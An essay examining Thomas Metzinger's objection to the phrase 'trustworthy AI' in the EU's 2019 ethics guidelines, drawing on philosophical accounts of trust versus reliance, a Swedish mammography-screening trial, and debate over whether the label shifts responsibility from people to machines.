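# Thomas Metzinger's Criticism of "Trustworthy AI"

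## What Metzinger wrote about the EU's 2019 guidelines

On 8 April 2019, the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the result of nine months' work. The group used the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, rejected the term in a newspaper as soon as the guidelines came out. Policymakers and companies well beyond the European Union have since adopted it.

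Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group from 2018 to 2020 for the European University Association, which represents about 850 universities. He was then professor of theoretical philosophy at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, and he works mainly on consciousness and the self.

Metzinger called the phrase "trustworthy AI" both nonsense and marketing. The first criticism is about the meaning of the words and the second is about people's intentions, so an argument for one may not support the other.

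### What the expert group meant by Trustworthy AI

The expert group put out a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. In the final version, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises, Trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful (it respects the laws that apply), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment. The group then set seven requirements for AI systems:

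- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data and control the quality of the data and access to them.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand its decisions, and they know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
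- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits all human beings, future generations included, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can get redress.

The list mixes properties that an engineer can measure in a machine, such as accuracy and reproducibility, with things that people do, such as oversight, audits and redress. On a charitable reading, then, the group always meant the machine together with the people around it. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, reports that the philosopher Mark Ryan found three objects of trust in the guidelines: the technology itself, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole "socio-technical system" they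 form.

But Ryan's list still includes the technology itself. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the guidelines rest on the assumption that people can trust an AI system as such. Metzinger attacked this assumption. It matters outside philosophy because, according to the same paper, the guidelines are the main basis for the approach to trustworthiness in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

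The guidelines were not binding. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta described them as a friendly offer to companies that wanted to commit themselves. In July 2020 the expert group turned the seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers who object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" usually start from the distinction between trust and mere reliance that Annette Baier drew in her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier defined trust as reliance on another person's good will. She imagined a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, without trusting anybody.

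When something fails, a person who merely relied on it is disappointed, while a person who trusted it can be betrayed, or at least feel let down. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

So one can rely on a person without trusting them. Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A clock has no will, so on this definition nobody can trust it. Freiman explains that other philosophers base trust on a moral commitment instead of good will. The result for machines is much the same, since a clock cannot make a commitment either. Freiman also quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery".

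"Trustworthy" means deserving of trust, which is different from being trusted or working well. Many swindlers are trusted without deserving it. A clock can be reliable or unreliable, but it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

The objection uses "trust" in a philosopher's sense, which includes the possibility of betrayal. But people also say that they trust their brakes, and economists usually treat trust as a matter of calculation and risk. In those senses, it is reasonable to call a machine trustworthy. The objection therefore depends on the premise that the guidelines needed the richer, philosophical sense.

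### The argument of the op-ed

*Ethics washing made in Europe* is the English version of an op-ed Metzinger wrote for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He opened by calling it "really good news" that Europe had taken the lead in the debate on AI ethics. He described the guidelines as a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also as the best in the world on their subject, and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

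Metzinger's attack on the guidelines' central idea takes up four sentences, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints. He began by calling the idea of a trustworthy AI "first and foremost, conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". By adding "or untrustworthy", he denied that machines are the kind of thing that can be either. He offered no argument for this and cited nobody. Freiman and others later linked the claim to Baier.

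Read literally, "only humans" is also too narrow for Metzinger's own purposes, since in his next sentence he wrote of "an untrustworthy corporation or government". Perhaps he meant the people who run them. Or perhaps he thought that organisations can be trustworthy in their own right, in which case someone could ask whether a hospital, with its staff, rules and software, can be trustworthy too.

Metzinger then writes that if an untrustworthy corporation or government behaves unethically and has "good, robust AI technology", it will behave unethically more effectively. This seems true. A face-recognition program that makes fewer mistakes, for example, is better for finding dissidents. But the same is true of most tools, and someone could accept it while believing that machines can be trustworthy, so it doesn't support his claim about the concept of trustworthy AI.

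A defender of the guidelines could reply that robustness is only one of the three components of Trustworthy AI, and that a system for hunting dissidents would fail on the other two. That holds as long as the people who assess the system know who will use it and what for, but not when a developer builds a decent system, passes every check and sells it to somebody else. Metzinger did not describe this case in 2019, but the worry applies to the guidelines only if something like it can happen.

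Metzinger concluded that the Trustworthy AI narrative is "in reality, about developing future markets", and that ethics debates serve as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

This does not follow. The claim that machines cannot be trustworthy is about a concept, and the claim that good tools help bad people is about consequences, so neither shows why the group's 52 members chose the phrase. They may have been confused, or they may have used "trustworthy" as economists would, or as shorthand for a machine with decent people in charge of it. The reverse inference fails too, because companies could have used "Reliable AI", the name that several critics prefer, just as well to open up markets.

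Evidence of who proposed the phrase, who wanted to keep it, and what they gained could close the gap. Metzinger had taken part in the drafting and claimed to know. In another line of the op-ed, which Freiman quotes, he called the Trustworthy AI story "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". That is a factual claim about where the phrase came from, and it is hard to check. Freiman looked for the origin of the term and could not find it, though the expert group's draft of December 2018 seems to have made it popular. Metzinger could also point to the make-up of the group, half of which came from industry by Klöver and Fanta's count, and to the absolute prohibitions that industry members had pushed out of the text. The charge of marketing therefore rests on an insider's testimony, not on the meaning of "trustworthy", and it needs checking against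 the record of the drafting.

Later critics often also complain that the phrase moves responsibility from people to machines. Metzinger came close to this complaint, but he did not mention responsibility, blame or liability in his four sentences. A reader could infer from them that if only humans can be trustworthy, and a better machine makes a bad owner more dangerous, then anyone who certifies the machine without considering the owner has checked the wrong thing. Freiman argued explicitly in 2022 that people who misplace their trust in AI systems come to attribute responsibility to things that cannot bear it, and that the designers and operators then escape proper moral and legal scrutiny.

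Metzinger both criticized and praised the guidelines in the rest of what he published that month. In the op-ed, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they glossed over hard problems such as explaining an AI's decisions. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), a blog post by a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines, quotes him as calling their legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent" and the first choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable". He thought the damage was in the treatment of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

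Metzinger said much the same to university leaders in Paris, calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" but still the "best thing we have on the planet right now", Times Higher Education reported.

Metzinger could call the guidelines the "best in the world" and still criticize them, because he considered the competition weak. He also praised the document itself while attacking its slogan and the uses that companies had for it. Near the end of the op-ed he wrote, "The first step is good", and he wanted universities and civil society to take over the discussion from industry. He told Klöver and Fanta that ethics was not enough and that Europe needed binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy.

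### What Metzinger wrote later

In the op-ed, Metzinger had hoped for firm prohibitions from the next European Commission. That Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, published a White Paper on AI, a statement of planned policy, on 19 February 2020. Two months later, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna and fellow member of the expert group, reviewed it. Tagesspiegel Background published their article in English as *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, and the main newspaper published it in both English and German under the German title *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*.

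The conceptual objection is still there, in a milder form. They wrote that everybody in the debate now knew there were "fundamental conceptual problems with calling a technology itself" trustworthy, as opposed to the people who use it. They also supplied the step that was missing in 2019, arguing that robust, reliable and largely transparent systems could end up in the hands of governments like those of Hungary or Poland, or of companies like Facebook or Google, who might use them against the White Paper's intentions.

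But the next sentence, "Nevertheless, the sustained emphasis on trustworthiness is ethically laudable," suggests that Metzinger did not think the phrase was mere nonsense. Later, after a passage on business models that depend on rage and division, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI".

The sentence is a criticism of Facebook only if some AI could be trustworthy. If none can be, it is equally true of every other company's AI. The capital letters in the English version suggest that they were using the expert group's label, with its three components and seven requirements, rather than the literal meaning of the adjective, though the German version has the ordinary adjective, "vertrauenswürdige KI". Either way, they had found a use for the phrase as a standard that a company's product can fail to meet because of how the company behaves. Since two people signed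 the article, it is unclear how much of this softening was Metzinger's own.

In *Geist aus der Flasche*, a 2021 interview for Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about universities, Metzinger called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (exactly right). As he put it, if people cannot trust American and Chinese technology in ethical matters, ethically trustworthy technology could give Europe a selling point in global competition. He applied the word "trustworthy" to technology here without reservation. He also proposed combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with climate protection and the Green Deal, the EU's environmental programme, as he and Coeckelbergh had done in 2020.

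Metzinger's opposition to selling things under the name of ethics was thus narrower than the op-ed made it sound. In 2019 he had used "developing future markets" as an accusation, but by 2021 he wanted Europe to win such markets, provided that the ethics was real. He doubted that it would be. Asked about the plan's chances, he said that the big European companies did not mean it, that they treated "ethical standards" as a marketing strategy and a decoration, and that they staged sham debates to gain time. All three texts make that charge in nearly the same words, and all three express the wish for a serious European ethics of AI. The objection to the word faded, from "nonsense" in the first text to "conceptual problems" in the second, and it does not appear in the third.

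In October 2025 Metzinger, by then emeritus, returned to the guidelines to discuss artificial consciousness. Metzinger (2025) wrote in *Applied ethics* that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" were still dismissing the topic when the expert group published the guidelines. He had fought over the topic at the time. Klöver and Fanta report that he and others wrote a section on long-term risks, including machines that might develop consciousness or even a morality of their own, and that it disappeared from the final text. In 2019 Metzinger thought such machines very unlikely, but in 2025 he cited with approval an argument that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1 per cent.

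This is hard to reconcile with "only humans can be trustworthy". A machine with a morality of its own might well be able to betray someone, and then it could be trustworthy or untrustworthy in Baier's full sense. The 2019 sentence makes better sense as a claim about the machines people were building then than about every possible machine. In 2025, Metzinger did not address this question. His most immediate worry was that people would come to believe, without good evidence, that AI systems are conscious, and he suggested forbidding language models to use the word "I".

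## Whether a machine can be trustworthy: the case of AI that reads mammograms

Gommers and colleagues published the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), which is the usual practice. In the other, radiologists used AI software. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

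These results are good evidence that this way of screening is reliable. It is less clear what anyone would add by calling it trustworthy.

The trial tested radiologists and software together. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the scans by risk and supported the radiologists' decisions. Low-risk and intermediate-risk scans went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two. Other researchers have compared software directly with human readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers five screening services, an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. The system would also have called back more women for further tests, 6.5% instead of 5.5%.

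Suppose a woman gets the all-clear and finds a lump eight months later. If the software and the radiologist both missed a faint tumour, she will be dismayed, but perhaps nobody has wronged her. If the people running the programme knew that the software often misses tumours in women like her and kept quiet, they have betrayed her. The software made the same mistake in both cases. This fits Metzinger's claim that only humans can be trustworthy, and Baier's distinction between reliance and trust.

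### The case for Metzinger's claim

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, and notes that Metzinger had suggested the same about AI in general. The paper starts with two examples. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and he relies on her to do it again. Brendan, who is chronically ill, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help with his pain. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

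One explanation of the difference, which Hatherley takes from the political scientist Russell Hardin, is that Brendan believes his doctor considers his interests because they are Brendan's. Software has no motives, so it cannot have this one. Hardin wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

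Hatherley's other explanation concerns obligation. A doctor who takes on a patient ought to do what the patient trusts her to do, and the patient can blame her if she doesn't. If a program misses a tumour and the patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the program, so people blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital instead. Hatherley compares confidence in an AI system to confidence that the sun will rise in the east, which may be complete without being trust.

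Hatherley's practical worry is that once software diagnoses better than doctors, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will rely on a machine where they used to trust a person. This worry fits Brendan's case better than breast screening. A woman who attends screening may never meet the radiologist who reads her scan, so there may be no personal relationship for the software to damage. If she trusts anything, it is probably the screening programme, and Hatherley sets aside trust in institutions in a footnote.

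In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) examines three accounts of trust. In all three, when I trust someone to do something, I am confident that they will do it, I believe that they are competent, and I am vulnerable if they fail. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. Mammography software seems to meet them already, since a trial supports confidence in it and a patient will suffer if it makes a mistake.

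The accounts differ over why the trusted party acts:

- On the affective account, they act out of goodwill, and the thought that someone is counting on them moves them. Ryan argues that programmers might give a machine something like motives, but that it would feel nothing, so nothing would matter to it.
- On the normative account, they act because they ought to, and others can hold them responsible if they don't. Ryan argues that machines cannot bear this responsibility.
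- On the rational account, their reasons don't matter. To trust them is to predict, after weighing the evidence, that they will deliver.

AI passes the test of the rational account, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His female employees can predict that he will behave and rely on it, but they don't trust him, so a good prediction isn't enough for trust. Following Onora O'Neill, Ryan adds that it isn't necessary either, since people sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when old enemies sign a peace treaty.

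The example of the employer is weaker than it looks. The women don't trust him because he has a bad motive, which he would act on if the sanctions were removed. Mammography software has no such hidden motive. The example shows that motives matter in those who have them, but a further argument is needed to show that something without motives cannot be trustworthy. Ryan's argument for this relies on betrayal, and nobody has grounds to feel betrayed when a lift is out of order.

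Most people will probably agree with Ryan about the lift. But the example settles the matter only if trust must include the possibility of betrayal, which defenders of the rational account deny. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, two philosophers in Glasgow, also point out in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) that people often say they trust their cars, and argue that anyone whose theory implies that all these people are mistaken must explain why. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, offer the explanation that the usage is figurative, since someone may call a car trustworthy but would not demand an apology from it when the engine fails to start.

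### Trust as a matter of track record

Some philosophers accept a less demanding notion of trust and ask when AI deserves it. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, examines a dispute between two of them, Baron and Fan. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain, as long as they have sound inductive grounds. Fan replies that the opacity of such systems rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

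The Swedish trial is an example of inductive grounds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, while the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, so at that stage the researchers presented the result only as evidence that detection had not declined. The full results gave radiologists more evidence, and nobody had to explain how the software recognises a tumour to produce any of these findings. But Metzinger's defenders can accept all of this, because good inductive grounds are what a person needs to rely on something.

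Andrea Ferrario and colleagues tried to distinguish trust from reliance without bringing in motives. On their account, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, a doctor at first checks a system's performance and keeps updating her beliefs about it. She trusts the system once she is ready to rely on it without further checks. Durán and Pozzi object that reliance doesn't need constant checking either, and this seems right, since most people rely on lifts without ever inspecting one. It would also be strange to encourage doctors in a screening programme to stop checking. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, including those the software had rated low risk.

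### A separate kind of trust for AI

Another reply distinguishes two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) applies this distinction to smartphone apps for diabetes. In its account, both concepts involve reliance, require some adherence to ethical principles, and apply when someone is vulnerable and runs a risk. The ethical part consists of things like goodwill and moral obligation between people, and of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy in an AI system.

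This reply has an advantage in screening. The figure of 80.5% is an average over all the women in the AI group, so it can hide worse results for a minority of them. Some programs that detect skin cancer, for example, perform much worse on dark skin. A health service that asked whether the software was trustworthy, in the sense of this reply, would have to check for such differences, which it could miss if it asked only about overall accuracy. The expert group's seven requirements also go well beyond accuracy. Nobody who uses the word in this sense is claiming that software has goodwill, so Metzinger's objection doesn't apply to them.

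However, Metzinger could accept every one of these requirements and still ask for a different word. The common features aren't unique to AI. Patients also rely on medicines and are vulnerable to them, and ethical rules govern how companies test and sell them, but few people would call aspirin trustworthy except in a loose sense. Defenders answer that AI differs from other products because it works with more autonomy and less transparency. That is true to some extent of mammography software, but it is a reason for more testing and oversight, and it doesn't bring the software any closer to having goodwill or commitment. Fairness between groups of patients is largely a matter of being reliable for each group. The word "trustworthy" is a useful reminder to check several things besides average accuracy, but a phrase like "reliable and fair" would serve much the same purpose.

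Giacomo Zanotti, a proponent of the two-concept view, has since argued in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* that people's actual trust in AI should not be the goal of responsible design, partly because trust depends on many non-rational influences that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes the related complaint that lists of requirements seem to be based on the assumption that people will trust a system once it meets them.

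Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that explaining an AI's output does not consistently increase trust and often reduces it, and that people sometimes trust a system because they have the illusion of an explanation. In screening, it would be a mistake to aim for as much trust as possible, because a radiologist who never doubts the software is not much use as a check on it.

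Zanotti's position makes it easier to use the expert group's label without encouraging credulity, but it also takes the label further from its ordinary meaning. If "trustworthy" means deserving of trust, it is a little odd to want machines to deserve trust that nobody should try to produce. This isn't odd if the word is a technical term for a set of standards, but then patients would have to read the standards to understand it.

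### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They apply this definition to both people and machines, and reject the idea that AI needs a special concept of trustworthiness. In their view, a machine has obligations because it has a function. They compare it to the human heart. Because the heart's function is to pump blood, there are facts about how it should work, even though it has no intentions and makes no promises.

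According to Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Simion and Kelp think artefacts get their functions from their designers' intentions and from a history of success. A knife has the function of cutting because its designer intended it to cut and because earlier knives cut well, which is part of why people still make them. If the two sources conflict, the history of success generally determines the function. So mammography software ought to find tumours, including difficult ones that its designer left out of the specification. The software is trustworthy in this respect to the extent that it has a strong disposition to find tumours when it works normally in normal conditions.

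*Beyond the algorithm*, a 2026 paper, praises this account for distinguishing trustworthiness from mere reliability without requiring goodwill. Kelp and Simion illustrate the difference with a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will do it tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them sandwiches, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't bring any. Software that looks for cancer is different because it is supposed to find cancer. Kelp and Simion conclude that it may not be so strange to say that an AI can betray someone.

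The account's main difficulty as a reply to Metzinger is that being supposed to work in a certain way is different from owing somebody something. Nobody blames a heart that stops or software that misses a tumour, so Hatherley's point about blame still stands.

Carter grants that the account gives the right result for AI that diagnoses cancer, whose function is to represent something accurately, but he objects that it fails for most AI systems, which have other functions. YouTube's recommender system, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and it has promoted conspiracy theories in the process. If functions of this kind count, then the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only functions of accurate representation count, then the account would class far too many systems as untrustworthy, because nearly all other AI would fail to qualify,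 including harmless systems such as AlphaCode, which writes computer programs.

Kelp and Simion reply that all functions count, and they accept that the recommender is therefore trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as a gangster who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. They hold that moral norms determine whether and how people should use such a system, but not how trustworthy it is.

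This is consistent, but it gives up what the expert group wanted from the word. Even a face-recognition program for finding dissidents would be trustworthy for that purpose. Simion and Kelp may have shown that "trustworthy AI" is not nonsense, but calling a system trustworthy in their sense does not assure people that it serves the public's interests.

They also argue on practical grounds that AI is now better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it and come to harm. This is a reason to tell patients about the evidence, but not to think that the software has goodwill or can take on a commitment. People also sometimes rely on what they distrust. For example, Baltes and colleagues note that many programmers use AI assistants whose accuracy they doubt.

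### Whether "only humans" is right

Carter calls YouTube's recommender "untrustworthy", and Pritchard (2026) uses the word in the title of *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. If Metzinger is right, these critics of AI make the same mistake as the expert group, unless they only mean that the systems are unreliable or harmful.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* reports that some defenders of trustworthy AI object to the claim that only humans can be trustworthy. They think it defines trust too narrowly and ignores how people commonly use the word. In 2021, the ethicists Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel pointed to the trust that people place in guide dogs, prostheses and institutions.

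Not all of these examples support the claim that mammography software can be trustworthy. A guide dog responds to its owner and may well care about her. If the dog is trustworthy, Metzinger is wrong that only humans can be, but the software has no such relationship with its users. A prosthetic leg is much more like the software, but when its wearer says she trusts it, she may simply mean that she relies on it without worrying.

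Institutions are the most awkward example for Metzinger, because the op-ed mentions untrustworthy corporations and governments. Ryan describes two views of trust in organisations. The first is that an organisation can itself have commitments to people, and they can trust it as a whole. The second is that trusting an organisation means trusting the people in it, which would let Metzinger keep his claim that "only humans" can be trustworthy.

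If a corporation can be untrustworthy in its own right, the claim that only humans can be trustworthy needs a different basis. A corporation presumably feels nothing, so trustworthiness could not depend on feeling, and the affective argument against machines would fail, though neither Metzinger nor Ryan draws this consequence. The normative argument would still hold. A hospital can promise to recall every woman with a suspicious scan, apologise when it breaks the promise and pay compensation, and mammography software can do none of these things. The claim would then become something like "only those who can take on commitments and answer for them can be trustworthy", which covers people and the institutions they form but still excludes the software.

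On either view, a screening programme can be trustworthy even if its software cannot. Several authors have reached similar conclusions. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* agrees that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that if AI can be trustworthy at all, it is trustworthy in the way institutions are. They understand an AI system as a complex system within a larger institution, and require it to be competent, to respond to the morally relevant facts and to give public evidence of both. For example, a screening programme could publish its detection rates for different groups of women and change its procedure when the rate for one group is low.

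Philip Nickel's account of trust fits the Swedish trial particularly well. Nickel thinks that doctors trust an AI system when they hand over some of their discretion to it and expect it to work as it should. The software in the trial had such discretion, since it influenced whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. But on Nickel's view the developers are obliged to make sure that the system works, and doctors trust them through it. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whether doctors trust the software at all. The objection hardly matters for Metzinger's purposes, because he could agree that doctors trust the developers.

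Fei Song has proposed that people should trust a network of humans and machines if the humans are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network can still treat some groups unjustly, even when every part works well and everyone means well. A screening programme might have honest staff and accurate software but still send its invitations in a way that misses the women who most need them, so checking each part separately is not enough.

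### Present and future machines

Metzinger's claim may cover all possible machines, but Ryan's argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, such as mammography software. Andrea Pedeferri (2021), who summarised *In AI We Trust* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, suggested reading its answer as "not yet", because a conscious AI might fare differently under the three accounts of trust. Song also holds that future AI could be trustworthy if it had goodwill and the right kind of agency.

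Metzinger's argument, as Hatherley and Ryan filled it in, depends on two premises. The first, about the concept of trust, is that anything trustworthy must have goodwill or be able to take on commitments. The second is that AI has neither, which future machines could make false. If Metzinger meant only the machines of 2019, which is the more plausible reading, then "conceptual nonsense" was an exaggeration, because the phrase "trustworthy AI" would make sense but not yet apply to anything.

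Consciousness alone would not make a machine trustworthy. Pedeferri notes that a conscious AI would not necessarily be a moral agent. It could have experiences and still be indifferent to the woman whose scan it was reading. To be trustworthy in the full sense, it would have to care about her or owe her something, and be capable of letting her down on purpose. Reading mammograms doesn't require such a machine, and a hospital might reasonably prefer one that can make mistakes but can't deliberately fail a patient.

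## Whether the phrase moves responsibility away from people: the case of the EU's AI rules

A machine cannot deserve blame when something goes wrong, because it cannot deliberately fail a patient. Many critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" fear that people will blame the machine anyway. They argue that calling a system trustworthy leads people to place their trust in the system itself. When it fails, people feel let down by the system and blame it, while those who built it, sold it or chose to use it escape scrutiny.

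These are claims about how people behave, so an analysis of the concept of trust cannot settle them. Someone could agree with Metzinger that the phrase is nonsense and still doubt that it has ever confused anybody about who is to blame. Metzinger did not argue in the op-ed that the phrase moves responsibility away from people. Others have, though their concerns differed.

### What the critics fear

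Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises, and that software is not a peer. But Bryson, a computer scientist, mainly argued that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that others can trace what it did and who was behind it. Human brains are harder to understand than any machine, yet societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what. Bryson wanted software companies to record who wrote which code, when and why, to test and monitor their products, and to be liable for damage unless they could prove they had taken due care.

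Otherwise, Bryson warned, malicious companies would evade liability by blaming the system's "autonomy or consciousness". Software with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company".

People have tried to shift responsibility onto AI systems. Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, cites a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 as one such proposal. The resolution asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. Neither attempt depended on the word "trustworthy". Bryson's article also came out a month before the expert group's draft, so it is better evidence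 of a danger in calling machines autonomous than in calling them trustworthy.

Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that the people who market AI as trustworthy are often the same people who call it "beyond the control" of its creators once it has been released. If so, the companies are making conflicting claims, and the first makes the second harder to sustain because customers can hold a company to its assurance that the product is trustworthy.

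Freiman blames the phrase itself. He thinks calling AI trustworthy anthropomorphises it, and that people anthropomorphise both single devices such as Siri and large systems, which they may treat like institutions. But he gives no case in which this led anyone to excuse the makers, and someone can talk to Siri as if it were a person and still complain to Apple.

Charlotte Stix, who works on AI policy, was more cautious in 2022. Stix found that the term conflates five meanings, including that the technology works safely, that it deserves its users' trust, and that its users merely see it as deserving trust. A lay reader might conclude that the system is responsible for its own trustworthiness. Stix called this risk speculative and said it did not reflect any discussion among policymakers at the time.

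*Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies* (Isaac, 2025) suggests how such a misunderstanding could arise. Developers who talk about trust tend to mean confidence in a whole process, including the people and the data, whereas users may hear a moral term applied to the AI system they are using and stop asking questions. Isaac cites a survey in which 73% of consumers worldwide said they trusted AI-generated content. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't show whom they would blame if the content turned out to be false.

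In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel worries more about power than about blame. Privacy lawyers used to ask whether people could trust the companies that held their data, and many wanted to give those companies legal duties of loyalty. With "trustworthy AI", the question became whether people could trust the system. Audits, benchmarks and safety evaluations now measure how the system performs, while the company's market power and political influence are overlooked. Even if nobody ever blamed a machine, and a company paid compensation for every error its software made, the company could still have more power than Angel thinks it should.

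### Trustworthy planes

Two civil-society organisations have turned the objection into advice for policymakers. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, written with members of a Swiss research task force, commented on the expert group's draft. The Open Knowledge Foundation later pointed out that nobody speaks of a "trustworthy" plane. Trust matters a great deal in aviation, but people place it in pilot training, oversight of aircraft design and safety rules. They use words like "safety" and "compliance" for the plane itself.

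The foundation accepted the seven requirements, most of which it classed as matters of oversight. But it argued that using a single label for all of them draws attention to the tool and reduces the organisations that should supervise it to one item on a list. It feared that the label would work like the one on organic fruit, so that an official could buy a certified system without considering whether to use AI for the job at all.

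The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that labels move blame. Aviation regulators also label the machine, by certifying planes as "airworthy". When two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, people blamed Boeing and the American regulator. As the foundation itself notes, agencies in other countries stopped relying on the American approval and insisted on certifying the plane themselves. The label didn't weaken accountability there, because investigators, regulators and courts could hold people responsible. So whether AI has similar institutions probably matters more than whether it has a similar label.

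### What the guidelines say about people

The expert group addressed much of this in its final guidelines. It wrote that striving for Trustworthy AI concerns not only the system but also the trustworthiness of "all actors and processes" in the system's socio-technical context throughout its life cycle. It compared AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where trust depends on the whole context and not just on the components. In the glossary, it conceded that people do not usually speak of trust as a property of machines.

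The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already listed trust in the laws and norms that govern AI and in the way businesses and public bodies run it, as well as trust in the technology itself. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it is "the actors and processes involved in AI systems" that should be lawful, ethical and robust.

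Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group, thought the word would have the opposite effect to the one the critics feared. Hasselbalch and Søe argue that "trustworthiness" directs attention to the developers, the companies and their business models, because it raises the question of whether they deserve trust, whereas "trust" directs attention to the public, who may simply have fallen for good public relations. However, they also allow that people might delegate trustworthiness to technology, which is the step Bryson and Freiman object to.

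The guidelines do not use the broad meaning consistently either. The draft's summary says that people will fully enjoy the benefits of AI only "if they can trust the technology". The European Commission's page about the final version lists seven requirements that "AI systems should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy", leaving out the actors and processes. More people will have read that page than the glossary. The page's entry on accountability calls for "mechanisms" to ensure responsibility but does not name anyone who must create them or answer for a failure.

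The guidelines give no grounds for holding the machine responsible, but a reader could easily finish them without knowing who is responsible. Because the guidelines were voluntary, they did not require anyone to find out.

### A rejected applicant

The AI Act is a better test because it has legal force and its first article lists the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes. If the word "trustworthy" shifted legal responsibility away from people, the shift should be visible in the Act.

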